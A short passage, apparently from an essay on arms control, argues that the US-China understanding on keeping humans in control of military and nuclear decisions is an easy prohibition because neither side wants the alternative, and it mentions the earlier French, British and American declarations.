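Prohibitions on things that neither side wants are easier, and the understanding on human control of military decisions is probably one such prohibition. It leaves both countries free to develop military AI as long as humans make the final choice. Countries outside the agreement are also less of a problem here. In 2022 France joined Britain and the United States in declaring that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, two years before Xi accepted the same principle.
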